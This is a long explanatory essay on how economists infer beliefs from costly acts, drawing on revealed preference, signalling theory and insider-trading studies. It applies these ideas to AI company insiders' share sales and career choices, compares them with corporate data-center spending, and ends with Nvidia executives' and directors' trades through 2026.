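# What AI insiders' own money and careers reveal about their beliefs, compared with corporate capital spending

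## How an act can reveal a belief, and what makes it hard to fake

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and companies that rent computing power to them, spend heavily on data centers, the chips inside and the power to run them. Capital spending, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. Commentators often treat the scale of this spending as proof that insiders expect AI to keep improving. An insider here is a person with non-public knowledge of AI development or of an AI company: an executive, director, employee or researcher, or someone who recently was one.

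Insiders also make decisions that put their own money or careers at stake, such as whether to sell their company's shares, take their pay in stock rather than cash, save for old age, bet in public, or resign. These decisions provide separate evidence of what insiders believe. Comparing this evidence with corporate spending requires a way to infer a belief from an act, a problem that economists have worked on for most of a century and found harder than it looks.

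### What a choice can show

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding the theory of consumer choice using only what people buy, without reference to what they think. Suppose a shopper buys one basket of goods when a cheaper basket was available. *Revelation of Preferences* (Laffont 2018) states the principle that, if she is rational, she must value the cheaper basket less, because she could have had it and passed it up. Economists call this revealed preference, and the phrase now covers any inference of what someone wants or believes from what they choose.

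Samuelson wanted to go further and define preferences as choices, without reference to anything mental. Economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry, and one of the entry's contrasts helps show why. Picking between two pieces of candy takes little more than liking one of them, but choosing a course of higher education depends on where a person thinks it will lead and how much she wants to end up there. Selling shares is like choosing a course, because it also depends on what the seller expects to happen.

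The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, called revealed preference an unclear notion and wanted economists to drop it. Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, argued that the preferences economists work with are states of mind, which determine choices only together with beliefs. He objects to the claim that preferences are nothing more than choices. Choices can still be evidence, but to infer a belief from one, an observer must already know what the person wanted and which options she had.

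An employee of an AI company might sell a third of her shares because she expects the price to fall. She might also want to diversify her wealth, even if she expects the price to rise. Or she might have a tax bill due, and this might be the only month of the year when the company allows sales. Her beliefs, her risk aversion and her constraints can all affect how much she sells, so the amount alone doesn't show how much each one mattered.

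Many combinations of preferences and expectations fit the same observed choices, so *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) recommends that economists ask people directly for their expectations, stated as probabilities. But AI insiders risk nothing by stating a probability, and an executive who is raising money has good reason to state a high one. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) gives the standard defence of inferring beliefs from choices instead: the method is meant to identify the beliefs that a person is ready to act on.

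### When a dollar is worth more in one future than in another

Even a bet, which seems the clearest evidence of belief because it concerns one event and has a price, can mislead completely. Baccelli describes a foreigner who wants to know who will win an election and watches how a local expert bets. The expert thinks a certain candidate will win, but she also thinks his victory would ruin the country so thoroughly that she would not care about her winnings. She therefore has no reason to bet on him, and the foreigner who copies her bets draws the wrong conclusion about who she expects to win.

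Economists call this state-dependent utility: the value of money to a person depends on which future arrives. The arithmetic is short. Suppose a researcher at an AI company gives probability *p* to an AI boom and 1 − *p* to a disappointment. An extra dollar is worth *a* to her in the boom and *b* in the disappointment. She will accept a bet that wins *W* in the boom and loses *L* in the disappointment if

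*p* × *a* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *b* × *L*.

The most she will risk per dollar of winnings is therefore [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [*a* / *b*]. An observer sees only that product. Suppose the researcher gives the boom a 50% chance and owns so much company stock that a dollar in the boom, when she would be rich anyway, is worth a quarter as much to her as a dollar in the disappointment. She will risk at most 25 cents to win a dollar. A person who values money equally in both futures and gives the boom a 20% chance would do the same.

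More data of the same kind would not help. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) sets out the general result that any rival belief giving every possible future some chance can explain all the same choices, provided the value of money in each future is rescaled to compensate. Leonard Savage, who built the classic theory of how choices reveal probabilities, knew about this gap. He wrote to fellow theorist Robert Aumann that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along."

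Tsakas offers a better method, at least for the laboratory. In his example, a man is paralysed by a neurological disease. His wife would value money far more if he recovered, so her bets on his recovery don't reliably show how likely she thinks it is. Suppose he enters a drug trial with a 50% chance of getting the real drug. An investigator offers the wife some bets on drug versus placebo that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he does not. Once the outcome is fixed, she has no reason to care which pill he took, so these bets reflect her beliefs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she puts the chance he had the drug at 60% if he recovers and 40% if he stays paralysed. These figures average to the known 50% only if she thinks recovery and paralysis are equally likely overall. It follows that she gives him a 60% chance of recovery with the drug and a 40% chance without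 it, and the 40% is the belief the investigator wanted to learn.

The method needs an investigator who designs the bets, so it doesn't help with share sales that executives have already made. It does suggest looking for acts where the insider has little else at stake, and finding out what else she owns. Tsakas points out that people who copy professional investors rarely allow for the portfolios they cannot see. *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* quotes a similar complaint from the economics blogger Noah Smith, who says that the risk of a bet depends on how it relates to everything else the bettor holds. An engineer whose salary and shares both depend on AI might bet against AI purely as insurance.

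### Six beliefs that are easy to run together

Even an observer who knew an insider's tastes and finances would still have to say which belief the act bears on. "She is bullish on AI" could mean any of several things:

- More computing power will keep producing better AI.
- Better AI will earn a great deal of money for somebody.
- This particular company will capture a good part of that money.
- The company's shares are worth more than their current price.
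- The large changes will come soon, within a few years.
- AI is dangerous, perhaps catastrophically so.

The beliefs on this list tend to go together, so people move from those at the top to those in the middle without noticing, but a person can hold one without the other. Suppose an engineer at a listed AI company is 95% sure that more computing power will keep producing better models. If it does, she thinks her employer is equally likely to keep its lead, which would make a share worth $150, or to lose most of the gains to customers through competition, which would make it worth $40. The average is $95. If progress stalls, she thinks a share will be worth $20. Her estimate of its value is therefore 0.95 × $95 + 0.05 × $20, or about $91. The share trades at $100, so she sells. A journalist who reported the sale as a loss of faith in AI progress would be wrong, because she still expects progress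 but thinks the share is overpriced.

Conversely, a colleague who is certain that progress will stall, and who agrees that a share would then be worth $20, should buy if a panic drops the price to $15.

Someone can believe that AI is dangerous and also hold the other beliefs. A person who resigns because she fears what her employer is building usually thinks the technology works and will keep improving, so her resignation may be decent evidence of her confidence in technical progress. A person who expects disaster can also rationally own AI shares, because they pay off in the futures where people survive to spend the money. The election expert reasoned the same way about bets. Most financial acts also don't show how soon someone expects change, since a shareholder who expects the boom in three years may hold the same stock as one who expects it in fifteen.

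### Acts that a doubter would avoid

Many insiders know that people are watching and gain from impressing them, a motive not considered so far. The economist Michael Spence worked out when an observer can still trust an act done with that motive.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) analyzes hiring, where an employer can see an applicant's education but not how productive she will be. In its numerical example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, and education does not change anyone's output. Getting *y* units of education costs less productive workers *y*, counting money, time and unpleasantness, but costs more productive workers only *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers will skip education if 1 is greater than 2 − *y\**, so *y\** must be more than 1. More productive workers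 will get *y\** units if 2 − *y\**/2 is greater than 1, so *y\** must be less than 2. With any threshold between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, so the employer can correctly infer each applicant's productivity from it.

Everything hangs on the difference in cost. If education were equally hard for both groups, then both would buy it or neither would, and the employer would learn nothing from a diploma. Stated for beliefs, the separating condition is that the gain from being believed must exceed what the act costs a believer and fall short of what it costs a non-believer:

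cost to a believer < gain from being believed < cost to a non-believer.

The condition can easily fail. Suppose an executive would gain $2 million, through pay and easier fundraising, if outsiders concluded that she expects her company's shares to do well. To convince them, she can buy shares with her own money and promise to hold them for three years. If she does expect the shares to do well, she expects their gains to make up for most of the risk of holding so much of her money in one company, leaving a net cost of 10 cents per dollar invested. A doubter in the same job would expect to lose 60 cents per dollar.

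If being believed is worth $2 million to the buyer, a $5 million purchase is good evidence of belief, because a believer bears a cost of only $0.5 million while a doubter would bear $3 million and so doesn't buy. If the purchase were only $2 million, the doubter's cost would fall to $1.2 million and he would buy too, so the purchase would not distinguish them. He would also make the $5 million purchase if being believed were worth $5 million, as it might be just before a big fundraising round. With the gain at $2 million, only purchases between about $3.3 million and $20 million separate believers from doubters. That range assumes buyers pay with their own money. If the company reimburses them, the doubter bears no cost, so a purchase of any size could come from either.

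Spence noted that any threshold inside the range will work, and which one prevails depends on what the observer expects. Signalling can also leave everyone worse off. In his example, if half the workers belong to each group and the employer ignores education, everybody earns 1.5. With a threshold of 1.5, the less productive earn 1, and the more productive earn 2 but are left with 1.25 after the 0.75 cost of education. Believers may therefore have good reason to prefer that nobody has to prove anything, and an executive's decision not to buy shares is weak evidence of doubt unless outsiders expected a believer to buy.

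Spence's model also deliberately leaves out reputation. Job applicants enter the market rarely and have no reputation to protect, so only the cost of the signal can make it credible. The head of a famous AI company has a reason to be honest that these applicants lack, because he will be asking the same investors for money again next year. That reason is weak, though, if his claim will take ten years to check.

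Biologists' debate about honest signals in animals helps clarify what makes a signal "costly". An influential early view held that honest signals must handicap the animals that send them, as a peacock's train was thought to do. Later models dropped that requirement. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (2018) presents one in which an honest signal can do the sender almost no harm, as long as faking it would do a lot. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (2023) adds that the peacock is a poor example, since the train does not hinder movement and males with longer trains take off faster. The test of an insider's act is therefore what a doubter would have lost by doing the same thing. An engineer who swaps salary for stock she expects to triple doesn't think she is giving anything up, but her choice is still informative because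 a colleague who expected the stock to collapse would have kept the salary.

### Signals and cues

Biologists distinguish signals, which evolved to convey information, from cues, which convey information but did not evolve to do so. A similar distinction is useful for people. A costly signal is an act that is meant to be seen and that would leave a person without the belief worse off. A cue is an act that carries information even though the person did not do it to be seen. Spence distinguished the two less sharply, since the job applicants in his model may go to college without thinking of it as signalling.

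*A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* treats cues and handicaps as ends of one range. It compares a trait with its "non-informational optimum", the level it would have if no other animal responded to it. The further the trait departs from that level, the more it looks like a display. The equivalent for a person is what she would have done if nobody could ever find out. A contribution to a retirement account is probably very close to that, while a share purchase that the company announces in a press release may be far from it.

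Cues have the advantage that the person isn't trying to mislead anyone. But they are harder to interpret, because she hasn't tried to make her reasons clear and may have had many. An act also stops being a cue once people start to watch for it. An executive who knows that reporters examine her trades has a reason to delay a sale she would otherwise make, and from then on she is holding her shares partly for appearances.

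Outsiders can also observe things about a person that she did not choose. Spence called attributes a person cannot change, such as age, "indices," and those she can change "signals." Shares that an employee cannot yet sell belong with the indices. Even if outsiders know she owns them, her continued ownership is no evidence of what she thinks they are worth.

### Kinds of cost

Political scientists borrowed the idea of costly signals to explain how governments convince one another that their threats are serious. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. A leader can sink costs by paying for something up front, such as a troop mobilization, or tie hands by making a public commitment that will bring punishment at home if he later backs down. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by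 tying their hands, even though that carries a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that, puzzlingly, the logic that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to operate in every real crisis.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) notes that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ both in when the sender incurs them and in whether they depend on what the sender does later. Combining these two properties gives four kinds of cost, so Quek adds two. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever the sender does, like the yearly bill for running a military base abroad. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can recover them by following through. Quek's example is a person who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed the bags.

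*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the four kinds to AI. Its examples mostly concern governments and companies, so the last column below adds comparable examples from the lives of individual insiders.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does the bill depend on what happens later? | Example from Quek or CSET | Counterpart for an AI insider |
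| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk | Now | No | Building a military base abroad | Giving up shares not yet earned, on resigning |
| Hands-tying | Later | Yes, the sender pays only on backing down | A public commitment to test AI models | A public bet, which costs money only if the forecast fails |
| Installment | Later | No | Long-running verification of AI systems | A lower salary in every year after leaving |
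| Reducible | Now | Yes, the sender recovers the cost by following through | Investment in AI models that people can interpret | Taking shares in place of cash, which pays off if the company prospers |

The idea of a costly signal needs adjusting before it applies to beliefs about AI. CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price on backing down or failing to make good. That suits a government's threat or promise, which concerns what the sender will do and which the sender can decide whether to keep. It suits a share purchase badly, because the buyer has pledged nothing and her belief concerns what the world will do. For beliefs, "if the sender follows through" has to become "if the belief turns out right". Contingent costs then look especially useful. Someone who makes a public bet or holds a package of shares loses if she is wrong but not if she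 is right, so these acts cost a doubter more than a believer almost by construction. A sunk cost has no such property built in. Someone who walks away from unearned shares has given up the same sum whether AI succeeds or fails, so the observer has to work out separately why a doubter would have given up less, or more.

Real acts usually combine more than one kind of cost. Mobilizing troops is the textbook example of a sunk cost, but Quek points out that it also ties hands. Building a base abroad is a sunk cost, and maintaining it is an installment cost. Quek roughly estimates that one nuclear base in Europe costs about $260 million a year to maintain. A data center also has sunk construction costs and installment costs for upkeep, but its cost is partly reducible because its revenue will repay the builder if demand for AI arrives.

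Do people respond to these differences? Quek ran four experiments in December 2017 with 1,707 American adults whom he recruited online. Each participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z over a piece of territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Each read about only one kind of cost and one level of it, and then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The averages were:

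| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Hands-tying | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost did not make sunk, hands-tying or installment signals more credible. Their credibility scores were slightly lower at a cost of 2 than at 0, though the differences could be chance. Even the highest installment cost added little credibility over a free threat, and that gain could also be chance. Quek suspects that people discount future payments. Only reducible costs raised credibility at every step.

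Comparisons down a column call for some caution. When the cost is zero, all four stories describe the same situation, in which X bears no cost whatever it does, yet the average ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone seems to have moved ratings by more than a point. The experiments also measure what persuades laypeople, not what is true of the sender. Still, the flat response to small costs agrees with the example of the executive's share purchase above, where the purchase had to reach a certain size before it distinguished one executive from another, so a token stake deserves about as much weight as a press statement.

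### Five tests

Later comparisons need a common set of questions, and the theory supplies them fairly directly.

- Who pays? Spence's condition concerns the cost to the person whose belief is in question. If somebody else bears it, a doubter can send the signal for free.
- How large is the stake relative to that person's wealth? A million dollars is most of what one engineer owns and a rounding error for some founders.
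- Did the person choose the timing? An act that falls on a date someone else fixed, or that the person herself fixed a year ago, says little about what she thinks this week.
- Can outsiders check it? This includes checking what else the person holds, since a hidden position can reverse the meaning of a visible one.
- What does the person gain from being believed? The larger this gain, the larger the cost has to be before the act means anything.

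The answers to these questions can't be added up into a score. Doing well on one can mean doing badly on another, because acts that outsiders can easily check are also the ones worth staging. A private decision about savings is less likely to be staged, but often the only evidence for it is the word of the person who made it. An act that does well on every other question can still reveal little about a person's beliefs if someone else bore the loss. CSET, for instance, treated Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a comparable product as an installment cost that showed restraint. Anthropic did forgo business, but the loss fell on the company and doesn't show how much any one person there gave up.

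Capital spending has the same weakness on a far larger scale. The sums are enormous, even for the company, and appear in its accounts, so capital spending does very well on size and on how easily it can be checked. Managers choose the timing, though pressure from rivals limits their choice. But they are spending shareholders' and lenders' money, and they gain a good deal from being believed, because a company that appears certain about AI can more easily attract capital, customers and researchers.

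Capital spending deserves some weight as evidence of what managers believe, because they see internal results that outsiders do not, boards and lenders examine their plans, and a chief executive who wastes tens of billions may lose the job. But a company can also build when its managers are fairly pessimistic. Suppose they see only a 20% chance that demand for AI will fill a $50 billion set of data centers, and that being caught without them in that case would cost the company $300 billion. Building avoids an expected loss of $60 billion, which is more than the data centers cost, so the managers build even though they see an 80% chance that demand won't fill them.

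Building a data center is better evidence of a manager's beliefs when the manager owns more of the company. A hired chief executive with 0.1% of the shares loses $1 million for every $1 billion the company wastes, and the extra pay and status from running a larger company could easily make up for that. A founder with 10% of the shares loses $100 million on the same waste.

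## What research on insider trading shows about purchases and sales

When executives and directors of a listed company in the United States buy or sell its shares, the public finds out within days. Economists have studied how shares performed after more than a million of these trades. Shares that insiders bought tended to beat the market, while shares they sold did, on the whole, about as well as other shares. A likely explanation for the second result is that people with most of their wealth in one company have good reason to sell even when they expect it to do well.

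### How a trade becomes public

Directors, senior officers and anyone who owns more than 10% of a US-listed company must report their trades in its shares on Form 4 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. They used to have until the tenth of the following month, as Hong and Li (2018) note in *The information content of sudden insider silence*, but since August 2002 the deadline has been two business days. The form gives the date, the price, the number of shares traded and how many the person still owns, but not the rest of their wealth. Engineers and researchers below officer rank don't have to file, however much they know about the company.

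Most of these trades are legal. US law forbids people to trade while they hold important information that the public lacks, which executives often have. Many companies therefore let executives trade only in windows, typically a few weeks starting just after quarterly results come out. An executive who sells on the first day of a window may have been waiting two months to sell.

Since 2000, executives have also been able to sell shares through plans under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1. An executive writes the plan when she has no inside information, and it fixes when and how a broker will sell her shares. The broker then follows it whatever she learns later, even in periods when, according to CCBJ, a journal for company lawyers, she would traditionally have been unable to trade. She can use the plan as a defence if she is accused of insider trading.

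In its original form the rule was easy to abuse. An executive could adopt a plan and sell the same day, or run several plans at once and cancel whichever ones no longer suited her. The SEC tightened the rule in December 2022. The main changes, which the SEC's *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosure* and Kim, Kim and Rajgopal (2025), in *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment*, describe, were these:

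- Directors and officers must wait at least 90 days between adopting or changing a plan and the first sale. The wait can stretch to 120 days if the company has not yet reported results for the quarter in which they adopted it.
- Other people, such as ordinary employees, must wait 30 days.
- Nobody may run overlapping plans, or use more than one single-trade plan in 12 months.
- Directors and officers must certify that they have no important private information when they adopt a plan.
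- Companies must disclose in their next quarterly or annual report which plans their directors and officers adopted or ended, and insiders must tick a box on Form 4 when they trade under a plan.

An executive whose broker sells shares under a plan in June must therefore have decided on the sale by March. Since then, the share price may have doubled, and she may have changed her mind about the company. The date she adopted the plan is a better guide to what she believed than the date of the sale. Insiders disclosed the adoption date for about 80% of plan sales after the rules changed, up from about 50% before.

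### Why an optimist sells

Suppose an executive can divide her wealth between her company's shares and a safe asset such as Treasury bills. In 1969 the economist Robert Merton worked out what fraction, *w*, she should keep in the shares if their returns vary randomly around a constant average:

*w* = (expected excess return) / (risk aversion × variance).

The excess return is how much more she expects the shares to earn each year than the safe rate. Variance is the square of volatility, the usual measure of how widely yearly returns vary. Risk aversion is a number that measures how much she dislikes risk. Someone with a risk aversion of 3 would accept a coin flip to double her wealth only if she stood to lose less than about 24% of it.

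The formula weighs the higher expected return from holding the shares against the added risk. Holding a fraction *w* of her wealth in the shares raises her expected return by *w* × expected excess return. She dislikes the added risk as much as a guaranteed yearly loss of ½ × risk aversion × *w*² × variance. Doubling the holding doubles the gain but quadruples the equivalent loss, so beyond some point more shares make her worse off.

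Suppose she expects the shares to earn 15% a year above the safe rate, which is very optimistic. With volatility of 50%, the variance is 0.25, and with risk aversion of 3, the formula gives 0.15 / (3 × 0.25), or 20% of her wealth. If she expected 30% a year above the safe rate, the formula would still give only 40%.

Many executives hold far more than that, because their companies have paid them in shares for years. An executive who has 95% of her wealth in her company's shares, and expects them to return 30 percentage points a year more than the safe rate, should sell more than half of them. Keeping them all would raise her expected return by 28.5 points a year, but the added risk would be as bad for her as losing 34 points a year, so she would be better off owning none. To justify holding 95%, she would have to expect the shares to beat the safe rate by about 71 points every year.

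The formula leaves out some things that affect real executives. Their salaries depend on the same company, and an index fund would give them some of the same return with less risk, so they have reason to hold even less. But founders may keep shares to keep control, and some boards require executives to own a minimum. Risk aversion also matters as much as forecasts. A person with a risk aversion of 6 who expects 30% wants to hold the same 20% as a person with a risk aversion of 3 who expects 15%, so an outsider who sees only their holdings can't tell which is which.

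Purchases are easier to interpret. An executive who already holds more of her company's stock than the formula recommends and buys more with her own cash is taking on risk she would normally want to reduce. She either expects the stock to do very well or wants other people to think she does.

### What happened after insiders bought and sold

Lakonishok and Lee (2001), in *Are Insider Trades Informative?*, studied about a million insider transactions in US-listed companies between 1975 and 1995. Managers sold about $8 billion of shares a year, in 1995 dollars, and bought about $1.7 billion. Each April, Lakonishok and Lee ranked companies by the balance of managers' purchases over sales in the previous six months. Over the next year, shares in the tenth of companies with the most buying returned nearly 8 percentage points more than shares in the tenth with the most selling. Part of that gap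 arose because insiders tended to buy shares in small companies with low valuations, which did well in those years anyway. After adjusting for size and valuation, the gap was 4.8 points.

Nearly all of it came from smaller companies. The table gives the average return over the following year, in percentage points above or below similar companies:

| Size of company | Managers mostly sold | Mixed | Managers mostly bought | No trades |
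| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | −0.9 | +0.6 | +3.1 | −0.5 |
| Medium | −1.0 | −0.4 | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| Large | +1.6 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |

Among large companies, shares that managers had mostly been selling did slightly better than shares they had mostly been buying. Lakonishok and Lee thought insiders at a large technology company such as Microsoft were much less likely to have an advantage over other investors than insiders at a small one. They found that when at least three insiders had bought large amounts of stock, small companies' shares went on to earn an extra return of about 7 percentage points. The extra return for large companies was only 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. Large sales by at least three insiders did not predict low returns in companies of any size.

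Selling did contain some information when Lakonishok and Lee added up trades across the whole market. The market returned over 10 percentage points a year more after periods when insiders as a group were buying than after periods when they were selling. The pattern remained after they adjusted for insiders' tendency to sell after prices rise. The study's twenty years include only a few market cycles, so this evidence is weaker than the number of trades suggests. Still, selling by insiders at many companies at once deserves more attention than selling at one.

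In *Estimating the Returns to Insider Trading*, Jeng, Metrick and Zeckhauser (2003) measured how much insiders themselves gain from trading. Using 208,055 purchases and 350,174 sales by officers and directors between 1975 and 1996, they modeled a fund that bought the same shares as insiders on the same day, in proportion to the money involved, and held them for six months. They chose six months because the law makes insiders hand over to the company any profit from buying and selling within that time. A second hypothetical fund held the shares insiders sold. The purchase fund returned 26.3% a year, the sales fund 15.9% and the market 15.6%. After adjustment for the kinds of shares involved, purchases still beat expectations by more than 6% a year, while the small shortfall on sales could easily be due to chance.

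Lakonishok and Lee found that purchases in small companies did significantly better than purchases in large ones, but Jeng and colleagues did not. Timing may explain the difference. Jeng and colleagues measured returns from the day of the trade, and half of the unusual gain came within a month. Lakonishok and Lee measured them only after insiders had reported their trades, often months later, when share prices at large companies may already have reflected the news.

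Jeng and colleagues also found that shares had typically beaten the market by about 12% in the 100 days before an insider sold them. Merton's formula predicts sales at such times, because a price rise makes an oversized holding even larger. Insiders who thought the price had risen too high would also sell then, but if that were the usual motive, the shares should have done badly afterwards.

### Routine and opportunistic trades

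If most sales are for diversification, the smaller number that insiders make because they expect bad news could be hard to spot. In *Decoding Inside Information*, Cohen, Malloy and Pomorski (2012) tried to separate the two. Among insiders who had traded several years in a row, they called those who traded in the same calendar month each year routine traders, and the rest opportunistic traders. Their example is two board members of a large company they call ABC Inc. One, who had traded every April for years, sold in April 1997, and the shares rose 3.2% over the next month. The other, who traded at irregular times, sold that December. The company then warned that it was still losing customers, news of a state government investigation came out, and the shares fell 12.6%.

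Across US companies from 1986 to 2007, a portfolio that bought what opportunistic traders bought and bet against what they sold earned 0.82% a month more than expected, or nearly 10% a year. The same strategy with routine traders earned no more than chance could explain. The 0.82% figure gives larger companies more weight and is only just statistically significant. When all companies count equally, the figure is 1.8% a month and clearly significant. Cohen and colleagues found the difference between opportunistic and routine traders in both large and small companies.

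More than half of the improvement came from separating the two kinds of sale. Because this compares one kind with the other, some of the gap may come from shares rising after routine sales rather than falling after opportunistic ones. Opportunistic selling is better evidence of pessimism than selling in general, but these results don't show that a typical opportunistic seller foresees a fall in the share price.

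The best-informed trades came from insiders who lived near the company and were not its chief executive, finance chief or chair, although reporters mostly watch the top executives.

### Sales under preset plans

Jagolinzer (2009), in *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade*, found that executives who traded through preset plans did better than colleagues without them, even though giving up control of the timing should remove any advantage from private information. The plan users' sales tended to come after the company had done well and before it did badly. According to an article on the legal commentary site Mondaq, his 2006 draft covered more than 100,000 plan trades by over 3,000 executives. Those trades beat the market by more than 6% over six months, against 1.9% for executives at the same companies who traded without plans. Executives could get this result by adopting a plan when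 they expected bad news, which the rule forbids but which is hard to prove. They could also cancel a plan when they expected good news, since SEC rules impose no insider trading liability without an actual trade.

In *Gaming the System*, Larcker, Lynch and colleagues (2021) examined 20,595 trading plans and $105 billion of sales between January 2016 and May 2020. They identified three warning signs: a short gap between adoption and first sale, a plan for a single block of shares, and a plan that an executive adopts and starts using just before an earnings announcement. The third was common. In 38% of plans, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the broker traded before the company announced earnings for the quarter in which the executive adopted the plan. Larcker and colleagues acknowledged that they could not determine whether any of these executives had traded on private information, according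 to the law firm blog Cooley PubCo (2021).

Fich, Parrino and Tran (2023), however, concluded that trades under the old plans were generally less opportunistic than trades outside them. Both findings could be true, since a minority of plans could be opportunistic while most are innocent.

Kim and colleagues studied the effects of the 2022 changes using 174,634 sales by officers and directors from 2021 to 2024, just over half of them under plans. Among plan sales with a known adoption date, the share made within 90 days of adoption fell from 31.1% before the changes to 1.7% afterwards. Shares had tended to fall relative to the market after plan sales under the old rules, but they rose slightly under the new ones. Returns in the 30 days after a plan sale were 1.9 percentage points higher than in the earlier period, and returns over 180 days were 6.3 points higher. Shares still tended to fall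 sharply just after sales outside plans.

The new rules may not explain all of the improvement. The earlier period included the 2022 bear market and the later one a strong rise, although the main result holds when Kim and colleagues leave out 2022. In March 2023, as the rules were coming into force, US prosecutors brought the first criminal case for insider trading under a preset plan, against Terren Peizer, chief executive of the health company Ontrak. He had begun selling three days after adopting a plan, knowing that the company was losing a major customer. The case alone could have scared other executives into behaving better.

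Whatever the cause, a plan sale since 2023 is even weaker evidence of pessimism than it used to be. Amazon and 48 other firms in the data strictly require plans for every insider sale, so the existence of a plan at those firms is no evidence of pessimism either. But Kim and colleagues found that shares tended to beat the market after a plan was cancelled. They identified 311 cancellations between June 2023 and June 2025, excluding those that simply reflected a departure, an expiry or a replacement plan. Outsiders learn of a cancellation 82 days after it happens, on average.

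### Trades that don't happen

Hong and Li looked for the same kind of restraint among insiders in general, using US trades from 1997 to 2013. They counted an insider as silent if, for example, she sold in January 2000 and January 2001 but not in January 2002. Shares of companies with at least one silent seller returned about 1.1 percentage points more than others over the next three months, and the companies reported higher profits. About 48% of silent insiders later resumed trading in the same direction as before, which is consistent with waiting for good news to raise the price. When insiders skipped a regular purchase, lower returns followed, but the link with profits was too weak to distinguish from chance.

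This kind of silence is common, which limits what outsiders can learn from one case. Two-thirds of insiders who had sold in the same month two years in a row did not sell in that month the following year. They cannot all have had secret good news, and Hong and Li say that private information explains only part of the silence.

A long stretch without any insider trades can be a bad sign. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *The Sound of Silence*, found lower returns after such periods than after periods of net selling, especially at companies where insiders ran a higher risk of lawsuits. They argue that insiders who foresee bad news don't want to buy but are afraid to sell, while those who do sell don't expect anything terrible. If so, an ordinary sale can be mildly reassuring. Whether a missing trade is good or bad news depends on what the insider would normally have done, so one year of Form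 4 filings is not enough to interpret it.

### Which trades deserve weight

An open-market purchase with the insider's own money deserves the most weight, especially when several insiders buy at once. Shares that an executive receives as pay don't count as purchases, since she put up no money. Sales are worth noticing when they are large, fall outside a trading plan and break with the seller's habits. The fraction of her holding that an insider sells is also useful, since Cohen and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Scott and Xu that found it helped predict returns. A cancelled plan or a skipped regular sale is modest evidence of optimism. A sale in the insider's usual month, or under a plan she adopted long before, deserves almost no weight.

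Even a purchase is weak evidence on its own, although across hundreds of thousands of trades, purchases clearly beat expectations on average. In the data of Jeng and colleagues, they did so by about 3.5% over six months, but a share with yearly volatility of 50% typically swings by about 35% over the same period. If returns follow a bell curve, such a share has roughly a 54% chance of beating expectations after an insider buys it, instead of 50%.

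These studies also test a narrow kind of belief. They measure whether a share beat the market, or similar shares, after the trade, which depends on whether the insider knew something the price did not yet reflect. How far AI will progress is a separate question, so the engineer described earlier could expect progress and still sell.

Insiders' unusual gains also stopped growing after about six months, both in the study by Jeng and colleagues and in the one by Cohen and colleagues. Opportunistic traders were good at anticipating earnings announcements, company forecasts and changes in analysts' opinions. None of these studies tested whether insiders can foresee how well a technology will work in ten years, and an executive could be very good at predicting her company's next earnings report without being able to do that.

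## Share sales by executives and directors of listed AI companies

Between 2024 and late 2026, executives and directors of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, sold several billion dollars' worth of its shares and bought almost none. Most of these sales reveal little about what the sellers expected from AI. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, sold less than 1% of his holding in each of two years, on schedules he had set in advance. Mark Stevens, a director, sold about 13% of his holding in under three weeks with no preset plan reported, so his sales deserve more attention.

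### What counts as a sale

Totals on investor websites can mix very different acts. Form 4 gives each transaction a letter code, which helps to separate them:

| Code on Form 4 | What happened | What it can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | The insider bought shares | Usually optimism about the price, sometimes a wish to look optimistic |
| S, with the plan box ticked | A broker sold under a preset plan | What the insider wanted when adopting the plan |
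| S, without the tick | The insider chose to sell now | Possibly pessimism, possibly a wish for cash or less risk |
| F | The insider gave up shares to pay tax or the price of an option | Almost nothing |
| G | The insider gave shares away | Almost nothing |
| A | The company granted shares, usually as pay | Nothing |

In December 2025, after he had finished selling for the year, Huang reported giving up $7.4 million of shares to cover tax, making a gift of shares and transferring others for no payment, none of which was a sale. His June 2026 entry in the transaction list kept by Trendlyne (2026), a stock data site, is also a payment of tax or an option's exercise price. The same list shows two directors each acquiring 1,211 shares that month as company grants, at a price of $0.

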